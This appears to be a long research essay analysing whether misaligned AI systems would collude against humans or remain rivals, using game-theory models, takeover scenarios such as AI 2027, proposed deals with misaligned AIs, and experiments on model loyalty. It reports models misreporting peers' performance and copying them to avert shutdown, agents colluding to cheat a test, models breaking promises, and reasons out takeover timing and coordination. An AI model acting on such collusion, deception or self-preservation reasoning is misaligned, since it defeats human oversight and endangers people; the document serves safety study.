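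Yudkowsky and Soares also think the danger would peak when misaligned systems were close to completing an aligned superintelligence for people. Success would end those systems' chance of controlling the universe's resources, so they would then search hardest for a way to combine. Small rewards for informing on the others might not stop them. If a joint attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and would give a system half of everything, joining is worth 5 per cent of everything to it, and a reward for informing has to be worth more than that. This calculation assumes that the system values each extra galaxy as much as the last. A system that mostly wanted a modest, secure supply of resources would inform for a much smaller reward.

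### How they might reach agreement

Two systems might cooperate without communicating. Suppose A and B must each decide separately whether to join a takeover or expose it. If both join, each gets 5, and if both expose it, each gets 1. If only one joins, it gets 0 and the other gets 6. Whatever B does, A gets more by exposing the takeover. But suppose A thinks that B reasons much as it does, and so will make the same choice as A with probability *r*. Joining is then worth 5*r* to A and exposing is worth *r* + 6(1 − *r*), so A should join if *r* is above 0.6.

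People who make this argument expect *r* to rise as AI systems improve. They say that every goal and situation has a best action, so good reasoners will converge on the same methods of finding it. Humans would be left out because they and the AI systems can't predict each other well.

Decision theorists dispute the step from *r* to joining. Under causal decision theory, A should ignore the correlation because its choice does not cause B's. Also, even if A and B both reason well and in the same way, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether to betray each other, because they have different goals and strengths.

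This guesswork would be unnecessary if AI systems could inspect each other or jointly build a successor. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to be able to do this. They argue that people could not take part, because people could neither propose a trustworthy design of their own nor recognise one meant to cheat them.

This exclusion follows from the assumption that alignment has failed. If people could verify what an AI system wanted, they could have built an aligned one. A or B might be able to teach people how to verify this, but that would add another party to share the gains with, and people could not check whether they were being taught honestly.

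A less exotic argument is that AI systems may combine against people because they can negotiate with each other more often than with people. A writer on the forum LessWrong imagines a pre-industrial tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, understand each other's hints and have other matters to bargain over. Each meeting gives them another chance to agree on terms that are better for them and worse for the tribe. AI systems could have a much larger advantage of this kind. If two systems exchange an offer every second and people answer once a day, the systems can exchange 86,400 offers before people respond to one.

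Critics of the analogy reply that colonial powers fought each other constantly, and that local peoples who chose sides fared very differently. The Cherokee did much better than the Pequot, for example. The writer answers that few of these peoples ended up better off for having played both sides. Both points seem right. Rivals often fail to combine against a weaker party, but the weaker party often loses anyway, so the two points together favour neither camp.

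### The trouble with unequal partners

The best-known story of a joint takeover is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In that ending, an American system, Agent-5, and a weaker Chinese system made by the company DeepCent build a successor whose goals mix theirs. In *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen Culp accepts that the two systems would have an incentive to cooperate but doubts that they could enforce the deal.

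Culp considers a simpler bargain, in which the two systems hold a lottery and the loser is deleted. His numbers are illustrative:

| | War | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent's system takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0 |

The lottery doubles each side's chance of winning, and both would prefer any lottery that gave Agent-5 between 40 and 90 per cent. But if Agent-5 lost the draw, it would get nothing by accepting deletion and would still have a 40 per cent chance of winning if it fought. DeepCent's system would have a 10 per cent chance in the same position. The loser will therefore fight, and because both sides can foresee this, the lottery can't settle the conflict. They could disarm before the draw, but the first to disarm would be defenceless against the other. As Culp points out, no stronger third party exists to enforce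 the result.

A jointly built successor could be that stronger party, if DeepCent's system could trust it. Suppose the successor will give DeepCent's system 20 per cent of all resources if Agent-5 has built it honestly, and nothing if Agent-5 has cheated. Going to war would instead give DeepCent's system a 10 per cent chance of getting everything. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should help build the successor only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that Agent-5 is honest.

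Agent-5 could offer more, since it would still prefer the deal to war if it gave away up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, DeepCent's system would accept if it saw at least a one-in-six chance that Agent-5 was honest. But an Agent-5 that planned to cheat could make the same offer, so the offer is no evidence of good faith. Culp compares this to what economists call a lemon problem, after used cars whose defects the buyer can't see.

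How much trust the weaker system needs also depends on how destructive a war would be. Suppose war destroyed both systems only 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise Agent-5 won 72 per cent of the time and DeepCent's system 18 per cent. If Agent-5 promised it a 20 per cent share, DeepCent's system would have to be 90 per cent sure that Agent-5 was honest. AI systems should therefore be more willing to gamble on a joint successor when a war would be more destructive to them.

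Culp's table does not include people. Of the outcomes it lists, only mutual destruction of the AI systems might leave people in charge, if enough of them survived, and the lottery removes that outcome. If the war would kill everyone anyway, people lose nothing when the systems draw lots instead.

### Merging goals in a hurry

Building a successor also takes time, during which human overseers might become suspicious or another developer might produce a stronger system. Culp expects the work to be slow because a model's goals are not stored in one place that another system could copy. He gives a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its values accurately and transplant them. Earlier in the story, a system called Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and Culp gives only a 7 per cent chance that a month would be enough to get the alignment right.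 He says these figures are intuitions, so they are rounded here from 90.1 and 7.4 per cent.

The argument behind these numbers is more convincing than the numbers themselves. If alignment is hard enough for people to fail at it, a misaligned system has reason to expect that it might fail too, and may put off building anything more powerful than itself. A system clever enough to overpower humanity may eventually be better at alignment as well, as critics usually reply, but it matters to people which ability comes first. A system might be able to do great harm years, or only weeks, before it could reliably align a successor with its own goals.

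The merged goal also needs careful design. A weighted sum of the original goals, which is a common suggestion, can leave one system with nothing. Suppose A and B each value resources in direct proportion to the amount they get, and the successor maximises 0.6 times A's payoff plus 0.4 times B's. Each unit of resources adds 0.6 if it goes to A's goal and 0.4 if it goes to B's, so the successor gives everything to A. To get a share, B would have to insist on a different formula. If A's share is *x*, a successor that maximises *x*^0.6 × (1 − *x*)^0.4 chooses *x* = 0.6, the split that the weights in the sum seem to imply. A weighted sum works better when the goals don't compete for the same things.

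A and B could avoid most of this by building a successor that only enforces a fixed division of resources. It would need to recognise who controls which resources, but not to contain either system's values. Culp's doubts about extracting values would then matter much less, but his doubts about verification would remain.

### Whether some systems would side with people

The scenario so far includes only AI systems that are indifferent to people. Critics of the case for collusion object that real systems would probably vary, and that some would be partly aligned. The partly aligned systems would share some concern for people, which gives them a natural basis for cooperation. The misaligned systems might band together in response, much as the Axis powers did in the Second World War despite having little in common.

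These critics also ask why misaligned AI systems would side with each other against people, since each system's goals conflict with those of the other systems as well as with those of people. One reply is that people pose the same threat to all AI systems, because people can shut them down or retrain them. Two systems that each want the universe for themselves can still share an interest in surviving long enough to compete for it. This shared interest exists while people are in control and weakens as they lose the power to shut systems down, though by then people also have less to offer an AI system that might side with them.

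A conspiracy can fail if a single member informs on it. If 20 systems each have a 5 per cent chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent when they decide independently, but only 5 per cent when they are copies that all decide alike. Variety among AI systems therefore protects people even when each system is very likely to join.

The engineer Eric Drexler has long favoured building on this by using many different systems for narrow, separate tasks. Some software developers go further and doubt that collusion would ever start, because a system that plans a patient's treatment, forgets the patient, and a moment later checks the design of a building has little opportunity to plot. But developers now also run agents that work for days and keep notes. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in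 July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate environments helped one another cheat on a test, though most of the activity came from a single model and the agents had no rival goals to overcome.

### Whether AI systems would keep our property rules

Misaligned AI systems might need laws, and those laws might also protect people. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should worry less about what capable robots want than about whether the robots obey a law that people can accept. He compares this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, Hanson expects people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world.

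Self-interest could lead AI systems to stop applying the existing law to people. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a powerful creature gains by taking someone's property if the property is worth more, after the expense of stealing it, than anything the owner would produce with it. But Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems that own property under the same law would have a reason not to expropriate people, because they would fear setting a precedent for their own expropriation.

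How strongly that fear deters B depends on how much people own. Suppose B owns 40 and people own 10, and B would get 4 of those 10 in a joint seizure. B loses by joining if the seizure raises its own risk of later losing everything by more than 10 percentage points. If people owned only 1, B would gain 0.4, and one extra percentage point of risk would be enough to deter it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems could easily respect each other's property and ignore ours. People don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. Humans gave no property rights to dodos, and until fairly recently often denied them to humans from other cultures. They argue that AI systems could respect the property only of parties able to defend themselves, and would much prefer this to a rule under which humans, who think more slowly, own nearly everything on Earth.

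The two sides assume different starting points. Hanson's retirees hold a small part of a vast economy, whereas the people Yudkowsky and Soares describe own most of the planet. Fear of a bad precedent protects small holdings much better than large ones. It also restrains weak systems more than strong ones, because the strongest system has little reason to expect to be expropriated. And if AI systems could inspect each other's minds, they could check whether a partner that robbed people would also rob them, so they would no longer fear the precedent.

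### Two scenarios

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AI systems present their joint successor as the guardian of a peace treaty. Once the successor no longer needs people, it kills almost all of them.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario with more competitors, has a different outcome. Agent-4, a misaligned American system that expects its developer to shut it down, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. China's leading system is also misaligned, and the two form an alliance. Neither can seize power alone at any point, so each has a reason to keep the agreement. They gain influence over several countries' militaries, but they estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and an aligned American system called Elara-3 is about to overtake them.

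The two misaligned systems then offer Elara-3 a settlement in which they leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The Chinese system gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. The systems design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the division. It must run on most of the world's AI chips, which takes about a year to arrange. For the first few months, governments keep the peace by using intrusive surveillance and shutting down roughly 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI, and the economy suffers badly.

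By the end, humanity has survived, grown rich and settled a quarter of space, but has permanently lost the rest. Most people never have a say in this. Only the highest levels of the American government know about the deal, and the Chinese government, among others, falls after the AI systems it relied on betrayed it.

Agent-4 and its partner get a 75 per cent share, although they are the weaker side and would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning everything in a war. If they cared only about their average share, they would accept any offer above 10 per cent. They get much more than that because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it serves, prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything.

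The story contains two agreements, with opposite effects on people. The pact between the misaligned systems creates a threat that neither could have posed alone, and the settlement with Elara-3 averts the war they threaten. Both agreements would have been easier to reach if AI systems were generally better at making deals. People fare better than in *AI 2027* largely because an aligned system takes part in the bargaining, and the scenario assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in the earlier story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. The scenario's author also thinks the treaty could plausibly have broken down, and that the misaligned systems would then have attempted a takeover and started a world war.

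### Whether current models favour one another

Experiments can at least test whether today's models treat other AI systems as allies. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose products, research papers and films from short descriptions. Each item had one description written by a human and one by a model. The models tended to choose the option described by a model. For products, they chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time.

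This preference could reflect loyalty or merely taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to see whether models had an extra preference for their own writing. The estimated effect was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, did not favour each other's text either. The preference therefore extends to text from other developers' models, which puts people at a disadvantage when they compete with AI systems for a model's business. But models could have this preference without any sense of a common cause. Żatuchin cites research in which models that judged texts gave higher scores to more predictable writing, whoever had produced it. The models in these data are also old.

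In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested group loyalty with a classic task from social psychology. They put 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients, choosing from 13 splits. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents, but this favouritism disappeared in all three versions of the task when the experimenters said that the other group was entirely human.

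If AI systems naturally allied against people, we would expect the reverse. Wang and colleagues think the agents have absorbed a norm about how to treat humans that limits their bias, and they warn that the norm can fail when an agent is unsure whether it is dealing with a human. A misaligned system might not have the norm. The result with two groups of agents is also relevant to A and B, because it suggests that an arbitrary label can divide AI systems.

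In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from American and Chinese developers tasks in which following instructions would lead to another AI system being shut down or deleted. The models knew about past dealings with this "peer", but nobody asked them to protect it. All eight sometimes did so anyway, for instance by misreporting its performance or saving a copy of it. They protected even peers that had been uncooperative, though they protected cooperative ones more often, and the highest rate was 99 per cent.

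*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same pattern in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. In an added comparison, the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Across the four models tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI.

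So the models may be reluctant to harm a colleague of any kind. That is still a problem for oversight, since people can't rely on one AI system to report honestly on another if it will lie to save the other. But it is poor evidence of solidarity among AI systems. In the Qwen 3.5 family, larger models also tended to protect their peers less than smaller ones did, so the behaviour may not increase with capability.

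None of these studies shows why one model helps another. Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate concern for others from self-interest in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. In their simulation, a model earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between options that give different amounts to itself and to another model. They varied whether the other model was described as the chooser's own "continuation", a "fork" of it, a model with different weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or one with similar goals.

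GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own if the other was a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and less highly otherwise. It was often willing to be shut down to give 10,000 credits to its continuation, but almost never to give them to a fork. The two descriptions differed only in the word "continuation" or "fork", so practical advantage can't explain the gap, and Perrault and Wilder infer that GPT-5.6 Sol has some concern for whatever it regards as itself. It was more calculating with less closely related models, and became more generous when it learned that future partners would see its choices. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved in broadly the same way.

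Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone. It valued other models' credits as highly as its own, would accept its own shutdown to keep another model running, and made much the same choices when they were public. The main exception was that it was more willing to let a model be shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games. Misaligned systems that resembled GPT-5.6 Sol would be less inclined to help each other if their goals differed. Different goals might hardly matter to systems that resembled Fable, but those systems would probably be kind to people too.

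Every partner in these tests was another AI model, so the results don't show whom the models would choose if people were on the other side. Perrault and Wilder also caution that small changes in how they framed the task could greatly alter the models' behaviour.

One variation resembles the situation in the argument about systems that reason alike. The experimenters told each model that they would simulate its situation many times and measure success by the average number of credits. A model that expects its copies to choose as it does should then cooperate with them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 instead became more selfish. Fable began to favour its own copies, but it valued the credits of models with different weights less. A and B would have different weights because they come from different companies.

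## What people could gain from rivalry: information, better bargains and time

Those who want to preserve the rivalry between A and B expect it to lead each system to expose the other, make both accept better terms from people, and delay any takeover. Without such effects, the rivalry does people no good, even if A and B never combine against them.

### Whether a rival would tell the truth

A has a reason to tell people that B is misaligned. People might shut B down, leaving A with one fewer competitor, and they might trust A more afterwards. But A would gain just as much from the accusation if B were aligned.

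Suppose people think there is a 30 per cent chance that B is misaligned. (The numbers about A and B in this section are invented.) If A would accuse B whether or not it was misaligned, an accusation leaves the chance at 30 per cent. If A is half as likely to accuse B when B is aligned as when it is misaligned, an accusation raises the chance to 46 per cent. If A must supply evidence, always has it when B is misaligned, and can fake it only one time in 20 when B is aligned, an accusation raises the chance to 90 per cent.

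A close ally of B would stay silent whether or not it knew of a problem, and an enemy would accuse B either way, so people learn as little from an enemy's unsupported claims as from a friend's. Hostility becomes useful once people can check what they are told. They can then learn even from A's silence. Suppose people think there is a 30 per cent chance that B is misaligned, and that A would find proof 60 per cent of the time if it were. If A would always hand over proof and could not fake it, hearing nothing from A should lower their estimate to about 15 per cent.

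Some evidence is easy to check. For example, A might give people an innocent-looking prompt that reliably makes B misbehave, and they could try it themselves. Activity logs are weaker evidence, because A could forge them. A could also create real evidence against B by provoking it into a damaging attack.

Even good evidence might not persuade people. One advocate of making deals with AI systems gives only a one-in-three chance that a system's confession of misalignment would convince enough people to matter, since many would take it for another odd answer to an unusual prompt. An accusation from a rival system is even easier to dismiss than a confession.

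A may also have reasons to keep quiet. If one developer trained both systems by the same methods, proof that the training failed for B would cast suspicion on A. A rival from another company would have less reason to worry about this. A might also agree to stay silent in exchange for something from B. If exposing B is worth 5 to A, and B would give up 30 to avoid exposure, both would prefer a deal in which B gives A any amount between 5 and 30, and people would never learn what A knows. B would need to trust A to stay silent after receiving its share. Better ways for AI systems to make binding promises could therefore deprive people of information even if the systems never planned a joint takeover.

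### Paying a misaligned system to cooperate

People could also try to pay a system for its help. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* assumes that a misaligned system will assist a takeover only if it expects to do better that way than by cooperating with people. It therefore argues that people should promise to reward cooperation. They would pay the reward after AI had become far more advanced, when they could easily check what the system had done and afford to pay it generously.

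Advocates of such deals are most hopeful about early misaligned systems, which are capable enough to be useful but have less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system can expect its developer to replace it soon, perhaps with a successor that has different goals. The successor doesn't exist yet, so it can't promise anything in return for help, whereas people can negotiate now. Under a deal, the early system could admit that it is misaligned, stop deliberately doing poor work on safety research, or help people guard against later systems.

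In return, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees would pursue the system's interests in any way that did no harm. The trustees would hold the contract, because an AI system is not a legal person and can't enforce one. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the bargain.

The system would have good reason to be suspicious, because its developer controls nearly everything it sees. The developer could also erase the system's memory of a negotiation and run it again, keeping whatever the system had given away, or retrain the system after it confessed. *Agenda*, a 2026 proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, suggests a "negotiation box" to deal with this. Each side would send an AI delegate that knew its secrets. The delegates would bargain in private and publish only the result,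 and their memories would then be wiped. Developers could also promise never to use a fake box as a trap, and keep that promise long enough for the record to appear in the data used to train new systems.

Critics object that this amounts to negotiating with terrorists. The usual answer is that refusing to pay ransoms removes kidnappers' reason to take hostages, but an already misaligned system may attempt a takeover whether or not anyone offers to pay it. *Agenda* admits that the line between trade and extortion can be blurry. A system that expects payment in proportion to the danger it poses also has a reason to become more dangerous.

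### How a rival changes the price

In one example in *Agenda*, a system with a 20 per cent chance of taking over the world offers to give up the attempt for a fifth of everything. If its developers reveal defences that cut its chance to 5 per cent, its share shrinks too. A rival that lowers the system's chance of success can reduce its share in the same way.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to A, which values every part of it equally and gets nothing if it tries to seize it and fails. With a 20 per cent chance of success, A refuses any offer worth less than 20. If a hostile B gets in the way and cuts that chance to 10 per cent, A will accept an offer worth 10. But if A and B can bind themselves to attack together and split the prize equally, and their joint chance is 50 per cent, each expects 25 and asks for at least that.

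| | Chance of a takeover | Lowest price for each system | Price for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| A and B, hostile to each other | 10% each | 10 | 20 |
| A and B, bound to each other | 50% jointly | 25 | 50 |

Peace of this kind raises the total people must pay from 20 to 50. If A and B merely stopped obstructing each other, people would pay 20 to each, or 40 in all. In the table, a hostile rival also saves people nothing compared with having no rival, because B halves A's price but people then have to pay B as well. Better security can do what B does, as the defences in *Agenda*'s example did, without adding a second dangerous system.

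Distrust makes the difference between rivals and allies much larger. If each system sees only a one-in-four chance that people will keep their promises, people must promise four times as much as they would if they were fully trusted. Two rival systems would then need promises of 40 each, which people could just cover from a prize of 100. Two allied systems would need 100 each, which is twice the whole prize.

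People also have to gain from a deal. If A is alone, paying it 20 to give up a 20 per cent chance of taking 100 gains people nothing on average. They would benefit only if they valued certainty or if the attempt itself would do damage. People can gain more from a deal when two systems plot together, because the plot threatens people with an average loss of 50 but is worth only 25 to each system. If people could win A over for 26, and B's chance of success then fell to 10 per cent, they could pay B 10 to give up too, spending 36 in total to avoid an average loss of 50. B might even accept 11 to abandon the plot first if it suspected that A was about to do so. A binding pact between A and B would prevent people from winning over either one separately and would remove B's reason to suspect A.

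All this applies to systems that want as much as they can get. People would give up little to satisfy a system that would be content with a millionth of the universe's resources, whether or not it has a rival. Some people would probably reward such a system afterwards even if nobody had promised to.

The advocate who doubted that confessions would persuade people has also roughly estimated how much deals could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The advocate assumes that a leading AI company promises 10 per cent of its equity to pay AI systems. In a world where systems often develop unintended goals and hide them, the promise is given a 15 per cent chance of winning over a system that would otherwise not have cooperated. The advocate halves this figure, mainly because some other system might have cooperated anyway. Cooperation would then cut the chance of a takeover by about 17 percentage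 points, from 50 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of a little over 1 point. Allowing for the chance that systems don't scheme like this, and the chance that people would find out anyway, lowers the reduction to about 0.14 points.

The advocate warns against taking these numbers at face value, and several are little more than guesses. The estimate is still relevant to rivalry because, in it, systems that want unlimited resources and expect other systems to have different goals are about twice as easy to win over as the average of the other kinds. But variety also makes payment less necessary. If people face ten varied systems, each with an even chance of cooperating unpaid, at least one almost certainly will. If they face three, each with a 20 per cent chance, raising each chance to 35 per cent increases the chance of at least one ally from 49 to 73 per cent.

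### Delay and early strikes

Rival AI systems may delay a takeover by obstructing whichever of them is ahead. If system A's victory over people would also destroy system B, then B has a strong reason to prevent it and may help people do so. B would lose that reason if the two agreed on a joint takeover. Obstruction could also delay work on alignment, because A could hold B back by sabotaging the laboratories that build competing AI systems, and one of those might be the closest to building an aligned system.

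Fear of being overtaken has the opposite effect. Let *P* be the chance that A would defeat people if it attacked now, and let *N* be the number of equally matched AI systems, including A, that would then fight over the world. A's chance of ending up in control is *P*/*N*. Suppose *P* starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, and *N* starts at 1. If *N* grows by half each year, A's chance of control rises by a third each year, so A waits between six and seven years, until it is nearly sure to defeat people. If *N* triples each year, A's chance of control falls by a third each year, so A does best to attack immediately, with a 1 per cent chance of success.

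The same logic favours quick plans over reliable ones. A plan that is certain to defeat people but isn't ready until there are eight competing systems gives A a 12.5 per cent chance of final victory. A plan that works only half the time but is ready when there are two gives it 25 per cent.

An early strike can be better for people than a late one. Suppose A would succeed 20 per cent of the time if it struck now and 60 per cent of the time if it waited three years. Let *f* be the chance that people use those years to make themselves safe. Waiting leads to a takeover with probability 0.6(1 − *f*), which is below 0.2 only if *f* is above two-thirds. If a failed strike, early or late, would destroy a tenth of what people have, they should prefer the delay once *f* is above about 56 per cent. Extra time helps people only if their defences are likely to improve faster than the systems' ability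 to overcome them.

Obstruction mostly holds back the leader, which would have been most likely to win, while fear of being overtaken mostly hurries the systems that are falling behind. Rivalry may therefore replace one late, well-prepared attack with several early, clumsy ones. That could make people safer, provided that failed attacks do limited damage and people learn from the first. If they learned nothing, 50 independent attacks, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, would have about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attack that failed to gain control could also still kill a great many people, for example by releasing an engineered disease.

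Even if AI systems were at peace with each other, a misaligned system would have reason to strike early, because developers replace their systems every few months, often with versions whose goals differ slightly.

### The Haudenosaunee between France and Britain

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, lived between two stronger rivals, New France and the English colonies. They were a confederacy of five nations, later six, in what is now New York State. Adelman and Aron argue in *From Borderlands to Borders* (1999) that competition between empires allowed Native peoples in several parts of North America to deflect colonial powers from their plans. If rivalry gives a weaker party leverage, the Haudenosaunee should have got good terms while both empires were present and worse ones after France left.

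The rivalry between England and France did not protect the Haudenosaunee at first. They fought New France in the 1690s as allies of the English. Richter's *Cultural Brokers and Intercultural Politics* (1988) describes this as an almost unmitigated disaster. French-led armies burned their villages, and the English gave little help. England and France made peace in 1697, but the war continued for the Haudenosaunee. Each empire claimed them as subjects, and at different times each insisted that the peace treaty did not cover them and that they could not negotiate for themselves.

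In 1701 the Haudenosaunee made treaties with both the French and the English. Richter stresses that they accepted a French demand to stay neutral in future wars between the two empires, after factions favouring the French, the English and neutrality had competed for influence. In return, they could trade freely and buy French goods at reduced prices, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Great Peace of Montreal, 1701*. *Iroquoia*, a 2025 history of the confederacy, places more emphasis on their gains, including more than forty years of relative peace and trade with both sides. Richter's account is compatible with this one. The Haudenosaunee did better by staying out of the rivalry than by fighting in it, but a defeat had led them to neutrality.

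Haudenosaunee help became expensive when Britain and France went back to war. *Iroquoia* reports that William Johnson, who managed Britain's relations with the confederacy, recorded nearly £20,000 in expenses between March 1755 and October 1756, when the British were losing. Yet only two Onondaga men helped defend Fort Oswego, a British post deep in Haudenosaunee territory. Johnson later tightened his terms. When Oneida and Tuscarora leaders came to him hungry in December 1758, after frost had ruined their crops, he made further aid depend on military service.

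Britain took Québec in 1759 and Montréal in 1760. According to *Iroquoia*, Haudenosaunee men then lost the leverage that had let them earn money and provisions by fighting. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, wanted to restrict their supply of weapons and ammunition, and expected them to support themselves by hunting and trading furs.

This roughly fits the argument about price, but Johnson had become less generous before Québec fell, because he was angry at how little his money had bought. Drought also ruined two harvests after the French defeat, so the hardship of those years had more than one cause. Being courted by both sides had itself caused hardship, since men who waited for British orders could not hunt and army livestock trampled the corn.

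A later rivalry went worse for the Six Nations. When the American colonies rebelled, the Six Nations declared that they would take no part. But the war split them, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site run by the US National Archives. Four nations sided mostly with Britain, while many Oneida and Tuscarora supported the Americans. EBSCO's *Indian Delegation Meets with Congress* notes that Britain and the United States then settled the war in 1783 without the Six Nations.

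One case can't show how often rivalry helps the weak, and rivalry among AI systems would probably help people less than it helped the Haudenosaunee. Both empires needed Haudenosaunee scouts and fighters, and the confederacy controlled the portage that linked Albany to the Great Lakes, while A and B may not need anything from people for long.

### Why leverage shrinks as the capability gap grows

How much A would offer people for their help depends on how much they improve its chance of winning. Suppose that A and B each have a strength of 10, that people have a strength of 2, and that A's chance of beating B equals its side's share of the total strength. If people join A, its chance rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent, so for a prize of 100, their help is worth 4.5 to A. If A and B both grow to 100 while people stay at 2, their help is worth only 0.5.

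People must also give up more in a deal over the same period. *Agenda* describes a system with a 99.9 per cent chance of taking over, so a deal would leave people 0.1 per cent of the universe. A hostile rival would not help them much at that point. If it halved the first system's chance and had the same chance itself, each system would ask for about 50 per cent, and people would still keep almost nothing. By then, people would also find it harder to check one system's evidence against another's, or to use a delay to catch up.

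People might keep their leverage for longer if the stronger side always won, as in the coalition model. B needs people there as long as their strength is greater than the gap between A and B. But that gap can outgrow people's strength even if A and B grow at the same rate. If A at 11 and B at 10 both became ten times as strong while people stayed at 2, the gap would grow from 1 to 10, and B would lose even with people's help.

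## Which ways of reducing conflict help people, and when

People could make a war between A and B less likely, or less harmful, by training away the systems' spite, giving them surrogate goals, or helping them make promises that each can check. Developers would have to start while people are still in control, because they may not be able to retrain the systems later. Most of the effects, good and bad, would come after people are no longer in control.

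### Better promises

While people are in control, they can enforce an agreement between A and B themselves. They can read its terms and shut both systems down if the deal turns out to cover the power grid as well as the data centres. Such enforcement probably prevents few wars, because A and B would rarely start one while people could switch them off for it.

Current models seem to need an enforcer. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measured how often language models broke public promises in six games. With four players, GPT-5 lied for its own gain and at the group's expense 22 per cent of the time on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 15 per cent of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 8 per cent. Nearly all of these lies came in two of the games. With five players, Claude's lies came in three other games, although its average hardly changed. Whether the models kept their word seems to have depended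 largely on what each game rewarded, so B could infer little from A's good record in one setting about what A would do in another.

Better promises prevent the most wars once control is contested. If A can bind itself not to exploit its future strength, B no longer has to attack A while A is growing. But in the coalition model, people lost their protection because the strongest system made a binding promise. The effect on people depends largely on who can use the new tools. A method that lets human auditors check A's goals would help people find misaligned systems. A method that works only between machines would let A and B make agreements that people can neither read nor join.

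After people have lost control, better promises can't help A and B take much more from them. Such promises could still prevent wars that would kill the survivors, but they could also make threats more convincing, so they could either reduce or increase suffering.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal redirects threats towards something harmless, which reduces the damage when bargaining fails but does not make bargaining more likely to succeed. The surrogate goal also gives A and B little help with a takeover, apart from whatever inspection methods B needs to prove that the goal is genuine.

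Surrogate goals would do the most good while control is contested, because people and systems that care about them still have something to concede, which makes them worth threatening. After people lose control, a surrogate goal helps only if some surviving system cares about the possible victims and has something a threatener wants.

A goal that developers install early therefore has to last. Forethought lists as an open question whether surrogate goals can credibly persist for a long time, especially while humans still help make decisions. One difficulty is that a developer who can retrain B can also delete its surrogate goal, which gives A a reason not to rely on it. Forethought proposes testing whether language models try to keep a surrogate goal when they modify themselves or design a successor.

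### Removing spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton count a general wish to harm others, vengefulness, and hostility towards one group as spite. They focus on spite partly because an agent will usually try to preserve its preferences, so a change in a system's preferences may outlast a change in how it bargains.

While people are in control, removing spite has small effects, some good and some bad. A and B would sabotage each other less, but B might need a larger reward to inform on A. Once control is contested, war becomes less likely if A and B are less spiteful, because they can agree on more ways of dividing the data centres.

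Reducing conflict most clearly benefits people after they have lost control. Macé and colleagues argue that a war between AI systems can greatly reduce the value of the future if at least one of them is aligned enough to take people's preferences into account. If every system is indifferent to people, the resources the systems lose in a war matter much less to people, as long as the fighting does not reach any survivors. Removing spite would remove a system's motive to make others suffer, which is dangerous whether or not the system has a rival.

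Removing spite could also make alliances against people easier. Macé and colleagues observe that spite might stop aligned AI systems from allying to deter misaligned ones, and it could obstruct a misaligned alliance in the same way. In the earlier example where A and B each chose whether to join a takeover or expose it, A did better by joining if it expected B to make the same choice with probability above 0.6. If each system subtracts *w* times the other's payoff from its own, that probability becomes

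6(1 + *w*)/(10 + 2*w*)

which is 0.82 at *w* = 0.5. A spiteful A needs more confidence in B because it shares the gains with a partner it dislikes, and because being betrayed hurts more when B profits from it. Removing the spite brings the threshold back down to 0.6.

The result changes if the spite extends to people. Suppose A and B seize the 50 that people hold and split it evenly, with *w* again 0.5.

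| Whom A is spiteful towards | What the seizure is worth to A |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 |
| B only | 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 |
| B and people | 25 − 12.5 + 25 = 37.5 |

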